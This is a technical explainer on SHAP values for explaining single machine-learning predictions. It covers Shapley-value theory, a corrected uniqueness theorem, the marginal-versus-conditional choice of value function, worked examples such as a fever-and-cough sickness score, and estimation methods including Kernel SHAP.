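# SHAP values as explanations of single predictions: assumptions, uses and limits

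## What a SHAP value is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. It splits a prediction into one number per input, and these numbers plus a fixed starting value add up exactly to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They took its splitting rule from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how members of a group should share what they earn together.

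A trained model is a function that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number such as a price, a probability or a score. This number is the prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and number of children and return the amount the bank could lend. When a model consists of thousands of decision trees or millions of neural-network weights, rather than a short formula, nobody can see how each feature enters into the prediction. An applicant offered 14,000 euros then has no way to tell what lowered the offer. Suppose the model's average output is 20,000 euros. SHAP might attribute −9,000 to the debts, +4,000 to the income and −1,000 to the children, and 20,000 − 9,000 + 4,000 − 1,000 = 14,000. Each of these three amounts is a SHAP value, which is one feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average or some other reference prediction.

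Such an explanation is local, meaning it concerns only this applicant. Another applicant with the same debts may get a different SHAP value for them, because the effect of debt in the model may depend on income. A global explanation concerns the whole model, for instance which features matter most to its accuracy over all applicants. The same arithmetic can produce global explanations too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes SAGE, a global relative of SHAP that divides a model's predictive performance over a data set among the features, whereas SHAP divides a single output.

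### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) proposed a way to measure what taking part in a game is worth to each player. His *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) later gave the definition in a form that is easy to calculate with. In this form, the players arrive one at a time in random order, with every order equally likely. A player's value is the average, over all the orders, of how much their arrival adds to what the players already present can earn.

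One of his examples is a market in gloves. One trader has a left glove, and two others have a right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove sells for nothing. The traders can arrive in six orders. The owner of the left glove completes a pair in the four orders where she doesn't come first, so her value is 2/3 of a dollar. The owner of a right glove completes a pair only by arriving second, just after the left glove. That happens in one order out of six, so each right glove owner has a value of 1/6 of a dollar. Under perfect competition the right gloves would sell for nothing, because there are more of them than left gloves. The Shapley value still gives their owners some credit, and it spreads credit in the same way over features that can replace one another in a model.

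To apply this to a prediction, let the features be the players. A coalition is then a subset $S$ of the features that the calculation treats as known, while it treats the others as absent. The value function $v$ is the rule that fixes what the model's output is taken to be, $v(S)$, when only the features in $S$ are known. If $N$ is the set of all features and $M$ is their number, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

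$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out $i$, including the empty one. The difference in the large brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the change in output when $i$ becomes known in addition to the features in $S$. The fraction is a weight, in which $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$ and the exclamation mark denotes the factorial. It equals the probability that, in a random order of the $M$ features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways, out of $M!$ possible orders. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single features and 1/3 for the pair.

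In the glove market, the rules of trade determine the function $v$. Shapley assumed that such a function represents the game adequately. A trained model has no such function, because most models need all their inputs to run. The analyst therefore has to decide what value to use as the lending model's output when the debts are unknown. Lundberg and Lee chose the expected prediction given the known features. Other choices can give different SHAP values for the same prediction.

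### A sickness score

In an example Lundberg and Lee devised for a user study, a model scores how sick a patient is from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 for a patient with exactly one symptom, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. The prediction to explain is for a patient with both symptoms, and the reference is a patient with neither. So $v$ is 0 for the empty coalition, 5 for fever alone, 5 for cough alone and 2 for the two together. The two features can become known in only two orders, fever first or cough first.

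| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | 2 |

In the formula's notation, fever's SHAP value is ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = +1. Cough's is also +1, and the two values sum to 2, the patient's score.

The +1 for fever is correctly calculated as the mean of two differences: +5 from adding fever to a patient with no symptoms, and −3 from adding it to a patient who already has a cough. This patient has a cough, so removing the fever would raise the score by 3 points, to 5. A reader who sees "+1 for fever" will probably conclude, wrongly, that the fever raises this patient's score by a point and that the score would drop without it.

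The same +1 follows from writing the score as 5 points for fever, 5 for cough and −8 for having both. Each symptom's SHAP value is its own 5 points plus half of the −8, which makes 5 − 4 = 1. A simpler model that adds one point for each symptom gives this patient the same score of 2 and the same two SHAP values, but without the fever its score would be 1 rather than 5. Nobody could tell from the SHAP values alone which model produced the score.

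### The explanation model and its three properties

Lundberg and Lee did not start from games. They started from the idea that an explanation of a prediction is itself a model, a simpler one, and they gave it the form

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i .$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is known and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is the base value (the output with no feature known), and $\phi_i$ is the credit given to feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee call any method with an explanation of this form an additive feature attribution method. A second function, $h_x$, converts the ones and zeros back into an input the original model can run on, so a "feature" can be larger than a single number. For example, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) divides a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into four blocks, and $h_x$ leaves blocks with a 1 unchanged and turns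 blocks with a 0 black.

The explanation model has no term for combinations of features, so it cannot always match the original model. For the sickness score, it starts at 0 and adds 1 for fever and 1 for cough. This gives the correct score of 2 when both symptoms are present, but a score of 1 for fever alone, where the original model gives 5.

Many sets of credits fit the additive form. To choose among them, Lundberg and Lee set out three properties. The first, local accuracy, requires the base value and the credits to add up exactly to the prediction, $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i x'_i$. Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the input coded as ones and zeros. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and other writers on attribution call it completeness. It applies only to the full input, so the misfit for fever alone does not violate it.

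The second property, missingness, assigns zero credit to a feature that the input lacks: if $x'_i=0$, then $\phi_i=0$. It has no effect when every cell in a table is filled in. Lundberg and Lee needed it to extend theorems about games to their class of explanations.

Consistency, the third, compares two models on the same input. Write $\Delta_i(S)$ for the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to coalition $S$ in the first model and $\Delta'_i(S)$ for its marginal contribution in the second, and let $\phi_i$ and $\phi'_i$ be the credits that the feature receives in the two models. If

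$$\Delta'_i(S)\ge\Delta_i(S)\quad\text{for every coalition } S \text{ that leaves } i \text{ out},$$

then $\phi'_i\ge\phi_i$. In words, if an analyst changes a model so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's credit must not go down. This is the property on which older measures for tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) failed. According to Lundberg and Lee's companion paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), those measures had the other two properties, but a feature could lose credit under them after a change that gave it more influence. Consistency does not settle how two features within one model should rank.

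### The uniqueness theorem

The central theorem of the 2017 paper is that, for a given value function, exactly one additive explanation has all three properties, and its credits are the Shapley values. If the theorem is right, any additive method that gives different numbers for the same value function must violate at least one of the properties.

Shapley's original argument, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, shows why so few conditions leave no freedom, though its list of conditions is slightly different. In a game where a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some group $T$ and nothing otherwise, players outside $T$ never add anything, so they get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share, $1/|T|$. Every possible value function is a weighted sum of such games, and Shapley's additivity condition says that the value of a sum of games is the sum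 of their values, so the conditions determine every player's share in every game. The sickness score is 5 times the game for fever, plus 5 times the game for cough, minus 8 times the game for the pair, and fever and cough each get half of the −8 because the members of a group share equally.

Lundberg and Lee relied on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, who dropped additivity and proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy, and strong monotonicity to consistency. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same amount. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry off their list, arguing that consistency already implies it.

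That step is wrong, as a counterexample from van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam shows. The counterexample is a rule that adds features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. If either of two features alone yields 1 and both together yield 3, the rule gives 1 to the feature that comes first and 2 to the other. The two features are interchangeable, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1.5. Yet the fixed-order rule has all three properties in the 2017 list. Its credits add up to the prediction, and absent features get nothing. It is consistent because each credit is a single marginal contribution, which cannot fall when all of that feature's marginal contributions rise or stay level. For the sickness score, a "fever first" rule would credit +5 to fever and −3 to cough.

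The repair is to restore symmetry, but only for features present in the input. If an absent feature and a present one behaved alike, symmetry would force the present one's credit to zero too, and the credits might then not sum to the prediction. With symmetry and consistency both restricted to present features, van Batenburg proves the theorem in full by turning the model into a game and applying Young's result. The thesis also corrects the formula printed with the 2017 theorem, which applies the weights for coalitions without feature $i$ to coalitions that contain it. In one of the thesis's examples, the resulting credits sum to 1 instead of 2. The formula given earlier in this section is correct, and Lundberg and Lee print it elsewhere in the 2017 paper.

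The error matters little to SHAP users, since hardly anyone would want to treat interchangeable features differently. But the faulty version has spread. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents SHAP values as the only ones with completeness and strong monotonicity, and Sarpong and Commey restate the theorem with the original three properties. The fixed-order rule is a counterexample to both statements. Even the corrected theorem only determines how to divide the output once someone has chosen $v$, not how to choose it.

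### What came before 2017

Shapley's rule was already well established in statistical modelling. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, applied it to a global question, the relative importance of the predictors in a regression. When predictors overlap, their coefficients become hard to interpret, and a useful predictor can even seem to contribute negatively to the fit. Lundberg and Lee describe their method as retraining the model on every subset of the features.

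Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions. The feature contributions they compute sum to the difference between the expected output and the prediction, as SHAP values do. They filled in absent features with values from the training data to avoid retraining, and they sampled coalitions instead of evaluating all of them. In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick independently developed a nearly identical sampling scheme as part of a broader framework named Quantitative Input Influence. Sarpong and Commey judge that the framework's lasting merit is that it separates what "influence" should mean from how to estimate it.

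Other methods were developed without game theory. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, switches parts of an input on and off and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, which it weights by a rule of thumb. DeepLIFT, by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues, compares a neural network's response to an input with its response to a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an earlier technique for neural networks, amounts to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero.

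Shapley values had already been used to explain single predictions before 2017. Lundberg and Lee observed that these six methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and claimed that Shapley values are the only explanations of that form with a set of properties including local accuracy and consistency. LIME, with its usual settings, violates one or both of these two properties, while DeepLIFT is locally accurate but not consistent. Lundberg and Lee also named SHAP values, defined them as the Shapley values of the model's conditional expectation, and introduced new ways to estimate them. One of these recovers Shapley values from a LIME-type regression by changing the weights.

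For a given model, input and rule for absent features, a SHAP value $\phi_i$ means only that making feature $i$ known changes the output by $\phi_i$ on average over all the orders in which the features can become known.

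## The choices and assumptions behind the number

For the patient with both fever and cough, whose sickness score was 2, each symptom had a SHAP value of +1 in a comparison with a patient who has no symptoms. A doctor might prefer to compare the patient with everyone else in the waiting room. Suppose the four combinations of symptoms are equally common there. The average score is then (0 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 3. If only the fever is known, the average is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, and the same holds for the cough. Each symptom's SHAP value is now ½(3.5 − 3) + ½(2 − 3.5) = −0.5.

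The sign flipped, even though the model, the patient and Shapley's rule stayed the same, because the calculation now uses a different replacement for an absent symptom. "The SHAP value of fever" has no definite meaning until the analyst specifies that replacement.

### What an absent feature stands for

Analysts mostly use one of three rules. In the formulas below, $\bar S$ is the set of features outside the coalition $S$, and $x_S$ contains the input $x$'s values for the features in $S$.

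The simplest rule takes every missing value from one fixed reference input $x'$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

The original fever-and-cough calculation used this rule, with the symptom-free patient as $x'$. According to *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), the standard reference is all zeros, which is also the average input if the analyst has standardised the features. A feature that already has its reference value gets no credit, because making it known changes nothing. With an all-black reference image, black pixels always get a SHAP value of zero, even if the model relies on them to recognise a dark object. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) see a use for this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A bank that has refused a loan can pick a reference with the applicant's own age, so that age drops out of the explanation and the credit goes to things the applicant could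 change.

The second rule replaces the single reference with background data, a sample of inputs such as the training set, and averages the model's output over it:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of the background data. This rule gives marginal SHAP values, which many writers call interventional. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) contains a proof that each of them is the average of the single-reference SHAP values over the background data. In the waiting room, fever gets +1 against a person with no symptoms and −3 against a person with only a cough. Against the two kinds of people who have a fever themselves, it gets 0. The average of these four numbers is −0.5, as before.

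Nobody in the waiting room has the average score of 3, since the only possible scores are 0, 2 and 5. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that this difficulty is general, because a SHAP explanation accounts for how a person's prediction differs from the average, and the average may not correspond to any case that person would recognise.

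After choosing the background data, the analyst can still take all the missing values from one background person or draw each value from a different person. Suppose fever and cough always occur together, and half the people have both. Taking both symptoms from the same person gives an average score of (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and a SHAP value of +0.5 for each symptom. Drawing the symptoms separately creates people with only one symptom, who don't exist in this population. This brings the average back to 3 and gives each symptom a SHAP value of −0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar example to prove that the two procedures are not equivalent. According to Kumar and colleagues, Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator from the 2017 paper, draws the missing values together, while Quantitative Input Influence draws them separately.

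The third rule averages only over cases that agree with the input on the known features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

where $X$ is a random input from the population. This gives conditional SHAP values, also called observational. If fever and cough always occur together, the fever settles the cough, and this rule never asks the model to score a patient with only one of them. If the features are independent, the known ones carry no information about the others, and the conditional and marginal rules coincide. Otherwise they generally differ.

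Lundberg and Lee, who defined SHAP values by the conditional rule, found exact computation difficult and offered two optional simplifications:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)]\;\approx\;f\bigl([z_S,\ \mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}]]\bigr).$$

Here $z$ is an input and $z_S$ its known part. The first step treats the features as independent, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal one. The second step also treats the model as linear and replaces the whole background sample with a single reference, the average input. This replacement can be very inaccurate for a nonlinear model. For example, if a model squares a feature that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average output is 1, but its output at the average input is 0.

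Kernel SHAP is defined with conditional expectations but computes marginal ones, which is why people often warn that SHAP "assumes independent features". Marginal SHAP values are well defined even when features are correlated. Independence matters when an analyst wants conditional values but computes marginal ones instead.

### A copied feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that takes two features and returns the first, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

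| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different results only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal rule then draws $x_1$ at random, while the conditional rule sets $x_1$ to 1 because $x_2$ is its copy. Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the conditional rule, each gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, so $x_2$ gets half the credit even though it has no effect on the model's output.

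### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues separate a feature in the world from the number that somebody feeds into the model. An applicant's real income has causes and effects of its own. The input field for income affects only the output of a program. To find out what the fields do, one sets some of them to fixed values and leaves the rest alone. Judea Pearl's theory of causality writes such an intervention with the symbol "do", and for a model with output $Y$ it gives

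$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal rule. The derivation requires only that the inputs determine the output, not any knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world. Conditioning would credit a feature with the effects of related features too, because a high value in one makes high values in the others more likely. On this view, the formula Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation should have been their definition, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were estimating the wrong quantity.

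Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position from the axioms. They want a feature that the model ignores to get zero. The Shapley value guarantees zero only to a player with no effect on $v$, and under the conditional rule a feature can affect $v$ without affecting $f$. They tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. Their fitted linear model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP still gave credit to the other seven features, including sex. An auditor who had required a model that ignores sex could wrongly conclude from those values that this model uses it.

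In another of their examples, a feature's conditional SHAP value falls when the feature raises the output. A model returns $100x+y$, and the data contain three equally common cases of $(x, y)$: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ is 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional SHAP value of $y$ falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because $y=1$ sometimes occurs with $x=0$ in these data, which lowers the expected output when $y=1$.

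Continuous measurements cause a cruder problem when no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values. As soon as one feature is known, the only matching case is the patient. Whichever feature comes first is therefore assigned the whole difference from the average prediction, so all the features end up with equal SHAP values, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting near matches as matches, but different tolerances gave different SHAP values, and they could not say which tolerance was right.

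Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which marginal SHAP values had smaller errors than conditional ones. This result adds little to their argument, because the conditional values could not have had smaller errors. They measured error against the model's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which is exactly the marginal SHAP value for a linear model.

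### The case for conditional SHAP

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to handle dependent features and report that the extended version comes closer to the true Shapley values. By "true" they mean conditional Shapley values, so their comparison favours one side by construction, as does the one by Janzing and colleagues.

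A better reason to condition is that the marginal rule queries the model on cases that cannot exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a data set with two measurements and a third column that holds their product. When the measurements are known and the product is absent, the marginal rule fills in a product from another case, which almost certainly doesn't match. The model never saw such an input in training, so its output may be close to arbitrary.

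The copied feature shows how much this can matter. A second model, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$, agrees with $f$ on every real case because the two columns are always equal in the data, which makes the last term zero. For the input (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives 0.5 and 0 for $f$, but 5.5 and −5 for $g$. The two models get different values only because marginal SHAP uses their outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models.

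Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, credit Frye and colleagues with drawing attention to this problem and conclude that marginal methods put too much weight on a model's algebra and too little on the statistics of its data. According to Sarpong and Commey, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes training a second model to fill in absent features with realistic values. A defender of marginal SHAP could answer that $g$ does depend heavily on $x_2$, and that this would matter if a data-entry error made the two columns differ.

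Conditional SHAP can also reveal a proxy, a feature that stands in for another. Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's neighbourhood and $x_2$ is race, in a city so segregated that one nearly determines the other. Marginal SHAP gives race a value of zero, correctly reflecting that the model doesn't use race as an input. Someone investigating discrimination may also want to know whether race predicts the model's decisions, and the conditional value of 0.25 shows that it does. But that value would mislead an auditor who only wanted to know whether the model uses race as an input.

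Conditional SHAP values are hard to estimate. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ different distributions, as Kumar and colleagues note, which is more than a million for 20 features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the need to model the conditional expectations as a disadvantage compared with marginal SHAP. An error in that extra modelling changes the SHAP values even if the model being explained is perfectly understood.

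### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP's inventors and two colleagues, Chen and Janizek, later argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it credits only features that the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because it accounts for correlations among the features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes one of their applications, which involved gene expression in patients with a type of blood cancer. The goal was to understand the biology, and conditional SHAP identified more of the true underlying variables.

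This seems the most sensible reading of the dispute. In the copied-feature example, 0.5 and 0 correctly describe what happens when someone changes the inputs, while 0.25 and 0.25 correctly describe what someone learns about the output by observing them. An analyst debugging a program usually wants the first pair, and a biologist usually wants the second. The labels "interventional" and "observational" still confuse even specialists. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines both approaches correctly but lists Aas and Frye as interventional and Sundararajan and Najmi as observational, which is the wrong way round.

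Kumar and colleagues are less conciliatory. They call the choice a catch-22, since marginal SHAP depends on impossible inputs and conditional SHAP depends on which columns the analyst includes. To see the second problem in the waiting room example, suppose the clinic's file records each patient's cough twice, in two identical columns, and every score stays the same. With one cough column, conditional SHAP gives fever −0.5 and cough −0.5. With two, it gives fever about −0.83 and each cough column about −0.08. Fever now looks ten times as important as either cough column, and the two cough columns together come to only −0.17. Fever's share grows because a cough column is more likely to come before it in a random order of three columns than in a random order of two.

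Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values suit only narrow settings in which they have a clear interpretation. Other researchers build value functions from a causal graph of the features, which requires the analyst to know even more. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal SHAP as the default for tabular data. They also recommend discussing conditional SHAP where features are correlated for structural reasons, such as when one column is computed from another. In July 2026 they still described the debate as ongoing.

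### A test of the independence assumption

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested the assumption that features are independent, to see how much ordinary correlation matters in practice. They generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which they compare to typical credit-risk or economic data. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the true weights were known.

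The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each data set. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two global methods, and compared each ranking with the one given by the true weights. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and negative for largely reversed ones. Over 500 repetitions, agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were negative. In many runs, one of the three strongest features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

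These results are a good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives the outcome in the world. They are weaker evidence about whether SHAP describes the model correctly, because the benchmark was the set of weights that generated the data. A model trained on correlated features can predict well by relying on substitutes for the true drivers, and even a perfectly accurate explanation of that model would differ from the benchmark. The post also doesn't state whether its SHAP values were marginal or conditional, so a reader cannot tell how much of the drop came from the explanation method and how much from what the models had learned.

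### Grouping the features and choosing the output

Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into meaningful clusters, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and explaining predictions by cluster. Aas and colleagues had already proposed explaining predictions by groups of dependent features. Grouping solves the problem in the simple cases above. If $x_1$ and its copy count as one feature, that feature gets 0.5 under both rules. If the two cough columns count as one, fever and cough return to −0.5 each. But the explanation then no longer shows which of the two columns the model uses, and when many columns are loosely related, choosing the groups takes judgement.

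The analyst must also decide which output to explain. A model that classifies loan applications can output a probability of repayment, the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default) or a yes or no. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the base value, the sign of a SHAP value and the most important feature can differ between these outputs of the same model.

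The sign of a SHAP value can depend on whether the model's output is expressed as a probability or in log-odds. Suppose a model has a single feature and the background data consist of two applicants with repayment probabilities of 50% and 99.9%. A third applicant has a probability of 90%. The background average is about 75%, so the feature's SHAP value for this applicant is about +0.15, and on this scale the feature helped the applicant. In log-odds, the background cases are 0 and 6.9, which average about 3.45, and the third applicant is at 2.2. The SHAP value is now about −1.26, so the feature no longer counts as helping. The sign changes because log-odds stretch the scale near certainty, so the 99.9% case raises the average much more.

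### One number per feature

Whatever the value function, SHAP treats every joint effect like the −8 points for having both symptoms, and splits it evenly among the features involved. Enouen and Liu write this as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\tilde f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

The sum runs over all groups $S$ that contain feature $i$, and $\tilde f_S$ is the part of the prediction that belongs to the group as a whole and to none of its smaller subgroups. In the waiting room with independent symptoms, fever alone contributes +0.5, cough alone +0.5 and the pair −2. Each symptom gets its own contribution plus half of the pair's, which is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

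Splitting the effect of an interaction evenly among features can hide differences between their values. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, regardless of its value. If there are two features, with values of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

One option is to report joint effects separately. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, gives credit to groups of features up to a chosen size. With a maximum size of two, the patient with both symptoms gets +0.5 for each symptom and −2 for the pair. Knowing either symptom alone therefore raises the expected score, while the combination lowers it, which isn't visible from the two SHAP values of −0.5. The explanation also gets longer, since 20 features form 190 pairs. A list of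 pairs still doesn't clearly show effects that depend on three or more features, a limit that Enouen and Liu prove for a related index, Faith-SHAP.

They prove that conditional SHAP values are enough to settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if no model in the class has interactions. They count redundancy between features as an interaction. In the copied-feature example, the parts are +0.5 for $x_1$, +0.5 for $x_2$ and −0.5 for the pair, because the second column adds nothing once the first is known. So you can't tell from a feature's SHAP value whether a joint effect comes from the model's structure or from duplicated information in the data.

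Enouen and Liu derive a practical check from this. The analyst trains a generalized additive model, a sum of separate curves, one per feature, on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or can reproduce its predictions, they consider SHAP values generally trustworthy for that data set. If it falls short, interactions matter and SHAP values will obscure them. Additive models with single-feature and pairwise terms do well on many tabular data sets, but Enouen and Liu found a large gap on a task of classifying birds in photographs.

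A failed check is more informative than a passed one. The copied-feature model is additive, so an additive model reproduces it perfectly, yet conditional SHAP still credits the unused column. Enouen and Liu's theorems allow for this because, when features are correlated, additive models can represent functions that contain interactions as they define them.

### What a report of SHAP values should state

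Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attributions of this kind. Four of them define the quantity:

- the model and the exact output, such as a probability or a log-odds score
- what counts as a feature, and any grouping
- the reference input or background data
- the value function

Two SHAP values may conflict without either being wrong if they differ on any of these points. For example, the +1 and the −0.5 for fever differ on the third and fourth.

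A study should also report how the analyst sampled coalitions, which axioms hold under the chosen settings, and how large the approximation error is, with sample sizes and random seeds. For evidence, it should report whether randomising the model's weights or the training labels changes the attributions, how the attributions score on at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and which known failures could apply.

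The disclosure can be short. Sarpong and Commey's example is a credit-risk model built from decision trees. The analyst explains the predicted probability of default, uses 14 columns as features, draws 1,000 reference cases from the training data, applies the marginal rule and computes the values exactly. Under known failures, the analyst warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist to authors and reviewers but do not present it as an agreed standard.

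## How SHAP values are estimated

The waiting-room example needed only four values of $v$, but $M$ features form $2^M$ coalitions, which is over a million for 20 features. If the analyst averages the model's output over 200 background cases for each coalition, a single explanation takes about 210 million runs of the model.

An analyst can reduce this computation in two ways. Evaluating only a sample of the coalitions works for any model but introduces some random error. For some kinds of model, such as decision trees, the analyst can instead use the model's structure to sum over all coalitions without listing them.

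### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows Shapley's definition directly. The analyst draws a random background case and a random order of the features, then replaces the background values one at a time, in that order, with the values of the input to be explained, and runs the model after each replacement. Each change in the output is one sample of the marginal contribution of the feature just replaced. The estimate for each feature is the average of its samples over many such passes.

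In the waiting room example, suppose one pass draws a background person who has only a cough, and the order "fever, then cough". The score starts at 5. Adding the patient's fever lowers it to 2, so fever contributes −3. Adding the patient's cough changes nothing, because the background person already had one. The two changes sum to 2 − 5, the patient's score minus the background person's. The same is true in every pass, so the estimates add up exactly to the prediction minus the average score of the background people drawn. Local accuracy therefore holds after a single pass, even though the individual values may still be far off.

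The error shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of passes. A single pass gives fever −3, 0 or +5, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. After 100 passes, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 2.5/√100 = 0.25, half the size of the SHAP value. Reducing it to 0.025 takes 10,000 passes.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's original scheme samples each feature separately, which lets the analyst take more draws for features whose contributions vary most. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found that this allocation reduces the largest errors but can bias the estimates if the minimum number of draws per feature is too low.

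### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates all the SHAP values together by regression:

1. Draw a set of coalitions.
2. For each coalition $S$, keep the input's values for the known features, fill in the absent ones from the background data, and average the model's output. This gives an estimate of $v(S)$.
3. Fit the additive explanation model $g$ to these outputs by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

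Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression recovers the Shapley values if it includes every coalition and gives a coalition of size $|S|$ the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{M}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, the weights are:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
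|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In practice, the software replaces these weights with the constraints that $\phi_0$ must equal $v(\varnothing)$ and that the base value and the credits must sum to the prediction.

The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions, which show most clearly what a single feature does, either almost alone or when added to nearly all the others. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven.

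In the waiting-room example, the constraints fix the base value at 3 and the sum of the two credits at 2 − 3 = −1. The outputs for fever alone and cough alone are both 3.5, and matching them would require a credit of +0.5 each, which is incompatible with a sum of −1. Since the two single-symptom coalitions have equal weights, the best fit gives each symptom −0.5. These are the correct SHAP values, although the fitted model misses both single-symptom outputs by 1 point.

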